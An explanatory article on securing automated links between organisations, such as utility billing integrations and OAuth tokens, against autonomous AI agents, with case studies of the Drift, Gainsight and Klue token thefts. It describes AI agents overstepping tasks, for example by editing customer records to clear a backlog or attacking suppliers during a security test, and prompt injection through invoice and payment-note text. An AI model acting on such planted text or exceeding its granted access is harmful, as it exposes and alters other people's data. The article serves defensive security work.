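# Securing automated links between organisations against autonomous AI agents

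## What are automated links between organisations, and what do they trust?

An automated link between organisations, which engineers usually call an integration, is a standing connection through which one organisation's software reads or changes data that another organisation holds. Companies and public bodies use these links to exchange bills, payments, meter readings and customer records. Staff on both sides agree on the arrangement, set it up and test it once. The two programs then exchange data, sometimes for decades, without anyone approving each transfer. The security question is whether what crosses the link years later still matches the original agreement. This question has become more pressing since AI agents, programs that choose their own steps, began to make some of the requests.

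In a hypothetical example, a water utility with 200,000 customers hires a payment company to take their card and bank payments. The payment company's software uses the link to read what a customer owes and to post payments, which means recording in the utility's billing system that the customer has paid. To do either, the software must present a credential, which is anything a caller uses to prove its identity or permission, such as a key, a certificate or a token. The payment company doesn't need to see meter readings, change addresses or issue refunds to do its job, but the link might still allow it to.

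### The forms that links take at utilities

Utilities run many links at once, and some of the systems behind them are old. *Utility Billing System (UBS) Software and Implementation Services*, a call for bids published by the City of Dayton, Ohio, in January 2026, lists thirteen interfaces to a billing system that dates from 1998 and serves about 60,000 accounts. Several connect it to the city's other programs, such as those for maps, document storage and staff logins. Others connect it to outside firms, including two banks that open mailed payments and report them to the city, which is called a lockbox service. A separate company prints and mails the bills.

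The simplest kind of link is a file that one side sends on a schedule. A water authority's tender on BidNet Direct, a site that lists public contracts, requires the payment processor to send a file of the day's transactions by 4 p.m. every weekday and to deposit the same total by the next business day. In another tender on the site, a city that sends its bills to an outside printer requires that the city start every file transfer, whether it is sending or receiving. This improves security because the printer never opens the connection and so needs no login to the city's systems.

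Electronic data interchange (EDI) is stricter about format. The Consumer Process Working Groups' *Data Exchange and Protocol Process Flows for Electric Deregulation* (2000), written for New Jersey's electricity market, defines EDI as the exchange of business documents between computers in standard, machine-readable formats. Each type of document has a number: 814 to enrol a customer with a supplier, 867 to report usage, 810 for an invoice, 820 for a payment. A large business can receive its power bills through EDI. We Energies' *Electronic Data Interchange (EDI) Billing* describes how the Wisconsin utility delivers 810 invoices to a customer's electronic mailbox and suggests paying them with an 820.

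EDI also lets one company put figures on another company's bill. Under the Pennsylvania PUC's *Implementation Guideline for Electronic Data Interchange* (2025), which also covers New Jersey, Delaware and Maryland, an energy supplier may calculate its own charges and send them to the local utility, which prints them on the household's bill. A shared reference number links the usage report, invoice and payment. The format has fields for written messages as well as amounts.

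Dayton wants its next billing system to connect through standard APIs. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a system accepts from other software. A file arrives once a day, whereas an API answers each request as it comes, so a customer on the payment page sees today's balance instead of last night's. The drawback is that the utility's system must accept requests at all hours from whoever presents the right credential.

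Many utilities buy these systems from vendors, and the same vendors' names recur. *Contract Opportunity for Electronic Bill Pay* (2024), a notice from San Francisco's public utilities commission (SFPUC), recommends KUBRA from a shortlist of four that included Paymentus. Paymentus is also one of ten vendors listed under the City of Austin's *Utility Payment Processor* tender. A vendor that wins several such contracts holds credentials for several utilities, so its security affects all of them.

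With Green Button Connect My Data, unlike these arrangements, the customer decides who gets the data. Green Button is a North American standard for sharing records of electricity, gas and water use. The Green Button Alliance's *Technical Information* describes two versions. With Download My Data, customers download a file of their own usage from the utility. With Connect My Data, they authorise a third party, such as a company that analyses energy costs, to fetch the data directly from the utility, and they can change or withdraw that permission at any time. The interface can also carry customer and billing data, according to the Green Button Alliance's *Green Button ESPI API*. Over 60 million US customers had Green Button access by 2016, according to Burns and Wollman's *Understanding the Green Button API Initiative and Why It Matters*.

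Although customers give permission individually, a third party can collect many customers' data in one request. Otherwise, a third party with many customers at one utility would have to make a separate request for each of them every day. The Green Button Alliance's *How Green Button Ingeniously Extended The OAuth Standard Without Forking It* (an article that currently carries a notice telling readers not to assume its accuracy) explains that the designers therefore added a bulk transfer, in which one daily request returns everything new. The Green Button Alliance's *Access Tokens* lists a separate credential for this transfer, which covers many customers' permissions at once. A vendor may also stand between the utility and the third parties. Oracle's *Opower Platform Supports Green Button Connect Integration* describes a utility platform that relies on a partner, UtilityAPI, to manage relations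 with third parties, so a utility that buys the service depends on the judgement of its supplier's partner.

### One OAuth exchange, step by step

Green Button and a large share of modern APIs use OAuth, the common standard that allows an account holder to let one service act on data at another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with the earlier practice of handing over the password. The outside application had to store the password and gained access to far more than it needed, and the owner could not cut off one application without changing the password, which cut off all of them. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) combines that standard and its later security fixes in a single text. It is still a draft, and the working group had set a target date of December 2026 for submitting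 it for approval.

Suppose that a customer of the invented utility wants the payment company's app to show her water balance and pay it.

1. Registration. Before any customer takes part, the payment company registers its app with the utility's authorisation server, the machine that issues tokens. The app receives an identifier, which is not secret, and the company sets up a credential of its own, preferably one based on a pair of cryptographic keys. The company also registers the exact web address to which customers' browsers will return.

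2. Consent. The app sends the customer's browser to the utility's authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants. She logs in there, so the payment company never sees her password, and the utility shows her what the company is requesting. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code.

3. Issue of tokens. The payment company's software presents the code together with its own credential. The server verifies both and returns an access token, a time-limited credential that the software will attach to each request. The token has a scope, meaning a set of named permissions: in this case, to read the balance and to post a payment. The server may grant a narrower scope than the app requested. It may also add a refresh token, which lasts longer and serves only to obtain new access tokens.

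4. Request. The app sends the utility's API a request for the account's balance, with the access token attached, over an encrypted connection.

5. Check. The API server must confirm that the token is valid and has not expired, that its scope covers this kind of request, and that it permits access to the particular data.

6. Reply. The server returns the balance, or an error. Once the access token has expired, the app presents the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new one. The customer does nothing and probably does not know that it has happened.

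Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which means that any party holding one can use it. Hardt and colleagues recommend, but do not require, tokens that work only for a caller who also holds a particular secret. They also point out that the authorisation server applies the utility's policy only when it creates a token, after which the API server need only validate the token. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that if a token lasts an hour, a decision made at 9:00 still governs a request at 9:50, unless the utility can revoke the token (cancel it before it expires).

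There is no customer consent step when the payment company acts for all customers at once. Each night its software has to post the day's payments to thousands of accounts, with no customer present to approve anything. OAuth has a shorter process for this, the client credentials grant, in which the company's software authenticates as itself and receives a token under an arrangement the utility made beforehand. In the invented example, that token reaches all 200,000 accounts, so it is more valuable to steal and more dangerous to misuse than a token for one customer's account. Green Button's bulk credential can be issued the same way.

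### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication identifies the client to the server, and authorisation then gives that client access rights, which determine what it may do. Wollman (2016) describes this order in a presentation on Green Button for the US standards institute NIST.

Identity checks and permission checks can fail separately. If a thief copies the payment company's bearer token and the utility's server accepts it, the utility is wrong about who is calling, even though every permission on the token is correct. If the real payment company requests the record of a customer who has always paid by cheque and never dealt with that company, the utility knows who is calling but may still hand over something it should not, and stronger proof of identity would not prevent that.

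Hardt and colleagues call OAuth "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol", because it does not specify how the account holder logs in. It does authenticate the client software when that software requests a token. They warn against a common shortcut in which an app uses its token to look up a user's identity and treats the result as proof that the user has logged in. The standard does not cover this practice.

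Scope is also less precise than it sounds. OAuth defines no scope values, so each utility or industry writes its own. Green Button's are fairly detailed. In one of the Alliance's examples, a customer of a fictitious gas and electricity company shares hourly electricity data and monthly gas data. Even so, a permission to read balances doesn't specify whose balances. That restriction requires object-level authorisation, which checks on every request that the caller may access the particular record. The OAuth draft requires the API server to make sure that the token permits access to the requested data, but it leaves the method to the implementer. In practice, the utility's own programmers or its vendor's have to write the check, and a link can pass all its acceptance tests without it.

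### What each side takes for granted

The utility in the example assumes that the payment company is honest, that the company keeps its credentials safe, that the company's software sends only the requests the two sides planned for, and that someone would notice if any of this stopped being true.

Utilities check a partner's honesty and competence, but mostly at the start. Since 2003, NYSEG, a utility in New York State, has required new energy suppliers to pass EDI testing and meet creditworthiness rules before it approves them, a process that takes up to three weeks. Green Button's rules likewise limit access to third parties that have met the regulator's requirements. These entry checks are sensible, but the utility can learn little from them about who will own the supplier or run its computers five years later.

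The utility has little control over whether the credentials stay safe. The OAuth draft requires the payment company to keep its tokens confidential in storage and in transit, and a contract can repeat that requirement, but the utility cannot inspect the company's servers to check that it complies.

Entry tests like NYSEG's also partly check the assumption about expected requests. They show that the partner's software can send correct messages, but not that it can't send others. This gap has mattered less than one might fear for ordinary programs, because they send only the requests their developers wrote. An API that would return any customer's balance to any valid token does no visible harm as long as its only caller requests only the balances it should. The caller's predictability makes up for the missing check, and both sides may be unaware that it is missing.

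A false payment is easier to notice than copied information. When a processor's daily file has to match its daily deposit, if someone posts a payment with no money behind it, the shortfall should show up within days. Copying all 200,000 balances would not change any total, so it would not show up in this check. Even routine faults can go unnoticed. The Pennsylvania guideline limits how many lines of charges a supplier may place on certain utilities' bills (ten each at Duquesne Light and PECO, fifteen at PPL), and those utilities leave any further charges off the bill without sending the supplier a rejection.

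### Where an autonomous agent fits badly

An autonomous agent is an AI model that plans and takes many steps with software tools, without a person approving each one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the identity-standards body OpenID Foundation, contrasts agents with conventional programs, whose rules developers fix in advance. An agent decides as it runs, based on the information available to it. It may also have to infer what the user wants from a forwarded email thread or a photograph of an invoice, whereas a click on a "pay" button records this clearly.

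*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which reviews about 80 sources, reports that such agents already work across organisational boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. An agent that reaches the invented utility's link might belong to an intruder, the payment company or the utility itself. South thinks OAuth works well for agents inside a single organisation's systems, but may fall short when they are highly autonomous or cross from one organisation to another, as any agent using a link like the payment company's would.

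Agents probably weaken the assumption about expected requests most. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model may respond differently when it receives the same input twice. A credential can therefore prove which agent is calling, but it can't guarantee how that agent will behave. How much this matters depends on what the agent can access. If the payment company gives its agent two prepared functions, one to read a balance and one to post a payment, the agent can still pick the wrong account or the wrong amount, but it can't make any other kind of request. If the agent holds the token and can write its own requests, it can try everything the API accepts, so an API that was safe only because its old caller sent the expected requests is no longer safe.

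Knowing that a partner is honest becomes less useful. The payment company may be honest, but its agent may still do things its staff never intended, for instance because it misread a task or followed text that someone had planted in the data. The assumption about credentials also becomes less reliable, since an agent with broad access to a company's files may find keys that nobody meant to give it.

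Shared API keys also make it harder for an organisation to notice that a partner has started using an agent. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If the payment company runs its new agent on a shared key, the utility's log will record the agent's requests under the same name as those from the payment program the utility has trusted for ten years.

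## How can an AI agent turn such a link into unauthorised access?

An agent may misuse the hypothetical utility's link because an attacker sent the agent, because someone misled it, or because it went too far in doing a job its owner gave it. The utility's log could look the same in all three cases, but each needs different defences.

An attacker's agent isn't authorised to use the link, so it has to obtain a credential or find a request that the utility answers without a proper check. The utility's best chance is to keep the agent out and cancel stolen credentials quickly. The agent's safety training offers little protection, since the attacker chooses the agent.

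An agent that has been misled still has a genuine credential from a genuine company. Suppose the payment company uses an agent to resolve disputed payments, and the agent mistakes something a customer writes in a dispute for an instruction. Stronger authentication would only confirm that the agent belongs to the payment company. Limiting what the agent can do after it reads text from outsiders helps more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, assumes that models are unreliable rather than malicious and concludes that a model's output should be treated only as a proposal, which another component approves or refuses.

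An agent can overstep its task without an attacker being involved. Suppose the payment company asks its agent to clear a backlog of unmatched payments, and the agent finds that it can match more of them by editing customers' account details. There is no hostile text to filter out, so the utility needs firm limits on what the link allows, and someone at the payment company who can stop the agent. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that an agent testing the security of a firm's own systems may also attack the firm's suppliers, without permission from the firm or the suppliers.

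### Names for the weaknesses

The usual names for ways of misusing a link come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2023) lists ten risks to APIs. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) point out in their guidance for NIST, *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, that three of these risks (numbers 1, 3 and 5) concern authorisation. The list describes flaws in a single API, but some ways of misusing a link need no such flaw, so several of the OWASP names used below fit only loosely.

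| Route | Closest OWASP entry | Agents that might take it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential used from elsewhere | API2, Broken Authentication | An attacker's |
| Permissions wider than the job | API5, Broken Function Level Authorization (loose) | Any |
| Missing object-level check | API1, Broken Object Level Authorization | Any |
| Confused deputy | API7, Server Side Request Forgery (one variety) | An attacker's, working through a genuine program |
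| Instructions hidden in exchanged data | API10, Unsafe Consumption of APIs | A misled one |
| Secrets that open the next system | API8, Security Misconfiguration (loose) | Any |

### Stolen credentials and wide permissions

Suppose an attacker's agent obtains the token that the payment company uses to post each night's payments. The utility has no direct way of knowing that the payment company failed to keep it safe. If it is a bearer token, the attacker can now read 200,000 balances and record payments that nobody made. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, point out that a long-lived token keeps working outside the agent, session and company it came from. That is how intruders in 2025 could use tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, to read other companies' customer records. The network address or the hour may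 look odd, but the request itself can be identical to one that the payment company sent yesterday.

The harm an agent can do with a stolen token depends on the token's permissions. Perhaps the utility gave the payment company the same role as its own call-centre staff, because that role already existed, and the role also covers refunds and changes of address. The old payment program never requested a refund, but an agent may, and the assumption about expected requests then fails. The server is working correctly when it pays the refund, because the token permits it. OWASP's API5 is therefore only a loose match. It covers APIs that fail to enforce the line between administrative and ordinary functions, whereas this API enforces exactly what the utility configured. The log shows an approved partner using an approved function, so a single refund wouldn't stand out, though a thousand might.

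Permissions can also be too wide in less visible ways. Chandramouli and Butcher describe records that a caller is allowed to see but that include fields meant for someone else, as when a request for a balance returns the whole customer file (OWASP's API3 covers this). They also single out the nightly batch job that touches many users' data. Applications have to exempt such a job from their usual check on the individual user, and each exemption is another chance to get the check wrong. The utility's nightly posting run is such a job.

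Hiding the key from the agent seems to solve only part of the problem, because the agent can still use everything the key permits without seeing it. Kenney and colleagues work for the company that makes a vault for this purpose, which adds the key to a request after the agent has composed it. They scored eight threats with and without the vault, on a scale that runs up to 25. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, not measurements, although the small improvement for excess permissions is unflattering for their company's product.

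### A missing check on the individual record

OWASP calls a missing object-level check Broken Object Level Authorization. Depending on the API, an intruder with one ordinary login could use this flaw to collect every customer's details.

Standard defences do badly here, as Barach (2026) explains in *AuthProbe*. The request comes from a valid session, has the correct form and carries no malicious code, so a firewall that checks for signs of an attack finds nothing. To recognise the misuse, a monitor needs data on who owns each record. *BACGUARD* (2026), which presents a tool for blocking such requests as they arrive, acknowledges that the tool's detection depends on access to this information. The utility keeps it in the billing database, but the firewall usually doesn't have it.

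Barach gives the example of McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform. In 2025, two researchers logged in to a dormant McHire test account whose user name and password were both 123456. They found an internal API that returned any applicant's chat transcript and contact details to a caller who supplied the applicant number. This made about 64 million records accessible. The vendor disputes the real-world scale and says the researchers viewed only a handful of records.

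Such a flaw can let a caller change records as well as read them. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) examined reports filed through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outside researchers to look for flaws in their products. In 41.7% of the 84 confirmed cases, the caller could change, delete or trigger something that belonged to someone else. At the utility, that might mean cancelling another household's payment plan. The sample consists of popular reports that firms chose to publish, and it under-represents finance and health care, so the proportion among billing systems could be quite different.

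Two other kinds of failure in Kaur's classification are particularly relevant to links between organisations. In the first, the server checks that a login is valid but not which organisation it belongs to. If several cities share a vendor's billing platform, a credential issued for one city could then open another's accounts. In the second, access outlasts the reason for it. For instance, a payment company's software may still be able to read the record of a customer who left last year.

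The flaw has lasted partly because no general fix exists. In *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American and Australian partners explain that every application has its own rules about who may see what, so developers can't simply install a library that applies them. Organisations that buy the software can do even less to fix it. The advisory links this type of flaw to a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files from a US financial organisation.

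### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a protected directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user chose the billing file for the debugging notes. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

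Hardy found it hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote the notes was correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen logical operators.

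Hardy favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging notes would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file would have none to give, and the compiler would not need to check any names.

The payment company's software is a deputy in this sense. It holds a token for all 200,000 accounts and takes requests from customers who are each entitled to see only one. Suppose an attacker's agent signs up as an ordinary customer and asks the app about a neighbour's account. If the app doesn't check that the customer is entitled to see that account, it forwards the request to the utility with the company's token. The utility receives a call from its real partner, from the usual address, about an account that the partner may read. Even a working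 object-level check at the utility would allow the call, unless the call also carried proof of which customer was asking. The attacker can therefore use an honest company's access without holding its token.

Chandramouli and Butcher count this among the biggest risks wherever one component handles credentials for several callers. They suggest splitting that component into smaller ones that each hold a single credential. If the payment company served a dozen utilities, a separate component for each would stop a mix-up at one from affecting the other eleven, but it would not prevent mix-ups between two customers of the same utility. The OWASP list has no general entry for confused deputies, but API7 covers one variety, in which a server fetches a caller-supplied web address without validating it.

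### Instructions hidden in exchanged data

Hardy's compiler could write to the wrong place, but its code fixed what task it performed. An AI agent works out what to do from the text it reads, so the wrong text can change its task. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Links between organisations carry a lot of text that an attacker could use this way, such as the message fields in electronic invoices and the notes on customers' accounts.

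Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a second agent, which handles finance, without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who called it, but it cannot tell that the payment was prompted by text in an invoice.

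The text can also come through an honest partner. Suppose the utility's staff use an agent to answer billing queries, and a customer writes an instruction in the note that accompanies a payment. The payment company delivers the note in the correct format. The utility's agent may then act on the instruction with the utility's permissions, which are wider than the payment company's. The utility had assumed that data from a trustworthy partner is safe to use. OWASP's API10 describes the same habit among developers, who tend to trust data from other companies' APIs more than user input. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* notes that attackers may therefore target the third-party service instead of the API itself.

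The utility might check every incoming request and still miss this, because the payment is genuine. The misuse begins later, inside the utility, when its agent reads the note, and the log records the misuse under that agent's name.

### Secrets that open the next system

An agent that has entered one system may find keys there that give access to another. Kenney and colleagues describe five stages. First, someone puts a reusable key into a message, a file or a tool's settings. Second, copies spread into conversation histories, logs and error reports. Third, planted text or a mistake by the model causes the key to be disclosed or misused. Fourth, the key grants broad access. Fifth, it stays valid for a long time, so it also works for whoever takes it elsewhere.

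A technician at the utility who is fixing a fault might paste the password for the document archive into a note on a customer's account. If the payment company's token can read notes, the utility has unintentionally shared its archive. The assumption that each side keeps its credentials safe has failed, this time at the utility, and an intruder looking for balances can also take scanned contracts. Billing systems are a likely place to find such passwords because they connect to many other systems. Dayton's, for example, has thirteen interfaces.

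Misplaced keys are common, although nobody knows how many of them work. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, whose detectors found about 23.8 million keys and passwords in code published on GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. They caution that the detectors' settings affect this figure and that a detected key may no longer work.

Each system's log can look normal on its own. The billing system records the payment company reading a note, and the archive records a technician opening documents. Only someone who compared the two logs would see the connection, and comparing them is harder when the systems belong to different organisations. This can also happen without an attacker, because an agent that lacks permission for one step of its task may come across a key that grants it.

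### What autonomy adds

Ordinary programs can already exploit such a link quickly, so speed alone does not explain what an AI agent adds. A script requesting one record a second would copy all 200,000 balances in under two and a half days. In 2023, before agents were a practical concern, CISA warned that attackers could use automated tools to find and exploit missing object-level checks at scale.

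An agent supplies some of the judgement that used to require a person. Barach points out that a conventional scanner working under a single login cannot tell which records belong to whom. Barach's own tool gets round this by following fixed rules: it reads the API's machine-readable description, looks up which records each of two test accounts owns, and checks whether either account can fetch the other's. This works well when an API is laid out as the tool expects, though Barach tested it only on an invented recruitment service. An agent can also read documentation written for human developers, notice when an error message doesn't match it, and change its approach.

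Research on repairing faulty permission checks gives some evidence of how well models understand permissions. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested models on 46 real flaws from six widely used applications. On average, the models repaired 38% in a single attempt and 66% with two simple aids, and the best agent repaired 79%. One patch happened to close a previously unknown flaw that had been in a data-transfer program for three years. Finding a missing check is a different skill from writing a correct one, but the two overlap, and an intruder would benefit from the same understanding.

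Agents can also combine small flaws. Two people found such a combination at McHire, where neither the forgotten test account nor the unchecked API would have exposed so much alone. Many copies of an agent could search all of a utility's interfaces for similar combinations at the same time, and continue long after a person would have given up.

Not every combination involves a flaw. Surapani and colleagues note that individually permitted reads can together reveal information that nobody approved sharing. For example, hourly water use, a street address and a change of billing address would together suggest which houses are empty.

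These advantages matter little to an attacker who has stolen the nightly token, since a script would be enough. But an agent probably improves an attacker's chances a good deal when getting in depends on finding an unchecked record type or a password in a note.

### Are the weaknesses new?

McKerchar argues that controls which stop a human intruder will also stop an AI agent. The article discusses incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models entered three organisations' live systems during security tests through familiar weaknesses: weak passwords, pages and services that required no login, and reused credentials. Some people who design new defences for agents also say that the principles are well established. Surapani and colleagues write that none of the principles in their review is new, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends Hardy's capabilities for an internet full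 of agents, 49 years after the trouble at Tymshare.

The sceptics are largely right about stolen credentials, wide permissions, missing checks and stray passwords. A stolen token that works only with a secret key, for example, is as useless to an agent as to a human. But organisations don't always apply the available remedies. Object-level authorisation failures came first on OWASP's API security list in 2019 and 2023, and many organisations have probably escaped harm because nobody made the effort to look for such flaws. Agents reduce the effort needed to find flaws and to repair them, although *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* identifies working out the precise policy each business intends as the next obstacle to repair. A utility could help by writing down who may see which records, which it may never have done.

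The sceptical case is weaker for misled agents. According to Kenney and colleagues, no published defence fully prevents prompt injection. Hardy's remedy also depends on the program using each capability for its proper purpose, and a model that reads a user's request and an invoice together may not keep the two apart. Capabilities would still limit the damage, since an agent that holds only a capability for reading invoices cannot pay one. However, Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this discipline from end to end.

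OWASP has since published a separate list for agents, and its entries seem to divide in a similar way. As TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes them, "tool misuse" and "identity and privilege abuse" are largely excessive access under new names. "Agent goal hijack", in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do, has no real counterpart on the API list.

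Employees also exceed their instructions, so overstepping isn't entirely new. But Surapani and colleagues observe that a permission to read files doesn't specify what the task is, which documents it involves or when it is finished. An employer can usually rely on an employee's common sense to fill in the rest, whereas an agent has only what its owner wrote.

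## How much damage has the breach of a single link done?

Several breaches since August 2025 show how much an intruder can reach with the credentials for one link. Published investigations attribute none of them to autonomous agents, but the breaches still help in judging the risk from agents, because a stolen token gives access to the same records whether a person or an agent uses it.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

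Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, a chatbot that answers visitors on other companies' websites. Many of these companies linked Drift to the customer records they kept on Salesforce. They approved the link through OAuth, and Drift's systems then held tokens that gave access to their data.

The intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company stored code, from as early as March 2025, long before the thefts began, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Over the next few months they downloaded files and added a guest user. They then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens for its customers' integrations. In its September account of the breach, Salesloft didn't explain how the intruders got into either place, or why it kept the tokens in Amazon's cloud.

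Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the group, which Google tracks as UNC6395, used the tokens to enter one company's Salesforce system after another and export large amounts of data, including the text of support cases. The thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The group didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid and belonged to an app that the customers had approved. Sender-constrained tokens, which also require a secret key, would have been harder to use this way.

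Because Drift was linked to so many organisations, one theft led to hundreds more. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google's Tyler McLellan explains that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the group access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The group then used a script to repeat the export at each one. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, or over 60 a day if all of them were.

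Larsen and colleagues think the group mainly wanted more credentials. It searched the exported data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. In September, a Google Cloud spokesperson told the AJC that the data certainly contained victims' secrets (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, had seen no further use of them by late August, but that was only days after the thefts, and a stolen password can remain useful for months.

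On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Salesloft wrongly told customers who hadn't linked Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the group had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and this narrow permission limited the damage.

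CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* reports that Drift offered connections to 58 outside tools, and that investigators advised customers to treat all of them as compromised. Mandiant also found a victim that may have stopped using Drift before the breach, though it was still checking this. If so, Drift had kept its access to that customer after their contract ended.

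The figure of 700 is an estimate of exposure, not a count of proven thefts. By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Companies don't always announce losing business contact details, so 22 is surely too low. The real number is probably in the hundreds. None of these figures measures how much each organisation lost.

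### One victim's timeline

Cloudflare (2025), which sells internet security services, published a timeline of the theft from its Salesforce system. The group entered on 12 August. It spent much of 14 August counting records, studying how staff handled support cases and checking how many requests the system would accept. It returned after a pause of nearly two days, and on 17 August it copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes.

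The group then deleted the export job to hide what it had done. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the attack from the remaining logs, and Larsen and colleagues also found that deleting jobs had left victims' logs intact. The logs showed afterwards what the group had taken, but they didn't lead anyone to stop the group during those five days, even though it was using Drift's credential for work that a website chatbot had no obvious reason to do.

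Cloudflare's data was stolen on 17 August, before the revocation on 20 August ended the campaign. Cloudflare began its response six days after the theft, on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the breach.

Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. Customers sometimes paste tokens into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and saw no suspicious activity involving them. However, there is some evidence that the group was trying out tokens. On 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, it tested one that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the group found it, but suggests that it might have come from another company's Drift data.

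Besides removing the chatbot, Cloudflare cleaned up by disconnecting every outside service from Salesforce, issuing new secrets for all of them and reconnecting them under stricter controls. If the City of Dayton did the same with its billing system, it would have to interrupt its bill printing and the payment reports from its banks.

### Later thefts from vendors

Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) places Drift in a series of attacks that ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026. In the earliest attacks, callers posing as IT support had to persuade employees at one company at a time to approve an app that the attackers controlled. The attackers then turned to vendors whose apps many companies had already approved. The data exports often looked just like the vendor's normal traffic and set off none of the usual alarms about suspicious logins.

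In November 2025, attackers used apps published by Gainsight, which sells software for managing relations with existing customers. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reports that Google believed the attackers might have reached more than 200 Salesforce systems, and traces the attack back to the Salesloft breach. If that is correct, the August theft helped to open a second vendor's links three months later, and the quiet after the revocation did not mean that the threat had ended. Salesforce again responded by revoking refresh tokens, according to Silverman (2026) in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*.

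TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* reports the attackers' claim that the two campaigns together affected almost 1,000 organisations. The attackers were extortionists with a reason to exaggerate, and the well-known companies they named had not confirmed any breach. But Google's two estimates add up to more than 900, so the claim is not absurd, although some organisations may be counted in both.

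The attackers' identity is less clear. During the Drift investigation, Google's Austin Larsen told Krebs on Security (2025) that there was no compelling evidence linking the thefts to ShinyHunters, a known extortion group, despite repeated claims of responsibility. By November, Larsen had linked the Gainsight attackers to that group. Microsoft is more cautious, describing methods "commonly associated" with it.

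In June 2026, a breach of Klue, which sells companies information about their competitors, followed the Drift pattern closely but unfolded much faster. Klue hired CrowdStrike to investigate, and Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on 11 June an intruder used a stolen GitHub credential to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' tokens. Microsoft's data show queries to Salesforce from one of the attackers' addresses on the same day. Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, and Klue replaced its OAuth credentials that morning.

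Attackers had used Drift's tokens for at least ten days, whereas Klue's seem to have been useful for about one. Even so, the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, names more than a dozen organisations that confirmed an impact, including the password manager LastPass and several other security companies. The fast response didn't save them, perhaps because copying the data can take minutes, as in the theft at Cloudflare.

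In its early account, the security company Huntress (2026), one of the victims, blamed a credential that Klue had created to test an integration, then abandoned without cancelling. CrowdStrike later identified the GitHub credential but couldn't establish how the intruder had obtained it. Both may be describing the same credential, in which case an unused link exposed all the links that customers were using.

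Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, but no passwords or payment card data. The attackers appear to have exported everything they could reach. The file names made the breach look much worse than it was. One suggested records from Stripe, the payment company, but Huntress had never used that integration, and the file held little more than dates.

The Klue attackers also turned to extortion within days. Huntress staff received an email on 16 June giving them 48 hours to reply, and the group, which calls itself Icarus, published data on 22 June. Another party then claimed to have the data too and produced a list of nearly 200 companies, which Huntress could not verify. Replacing the tokens had ended the attackers' access but could not recover the data they had already copied.

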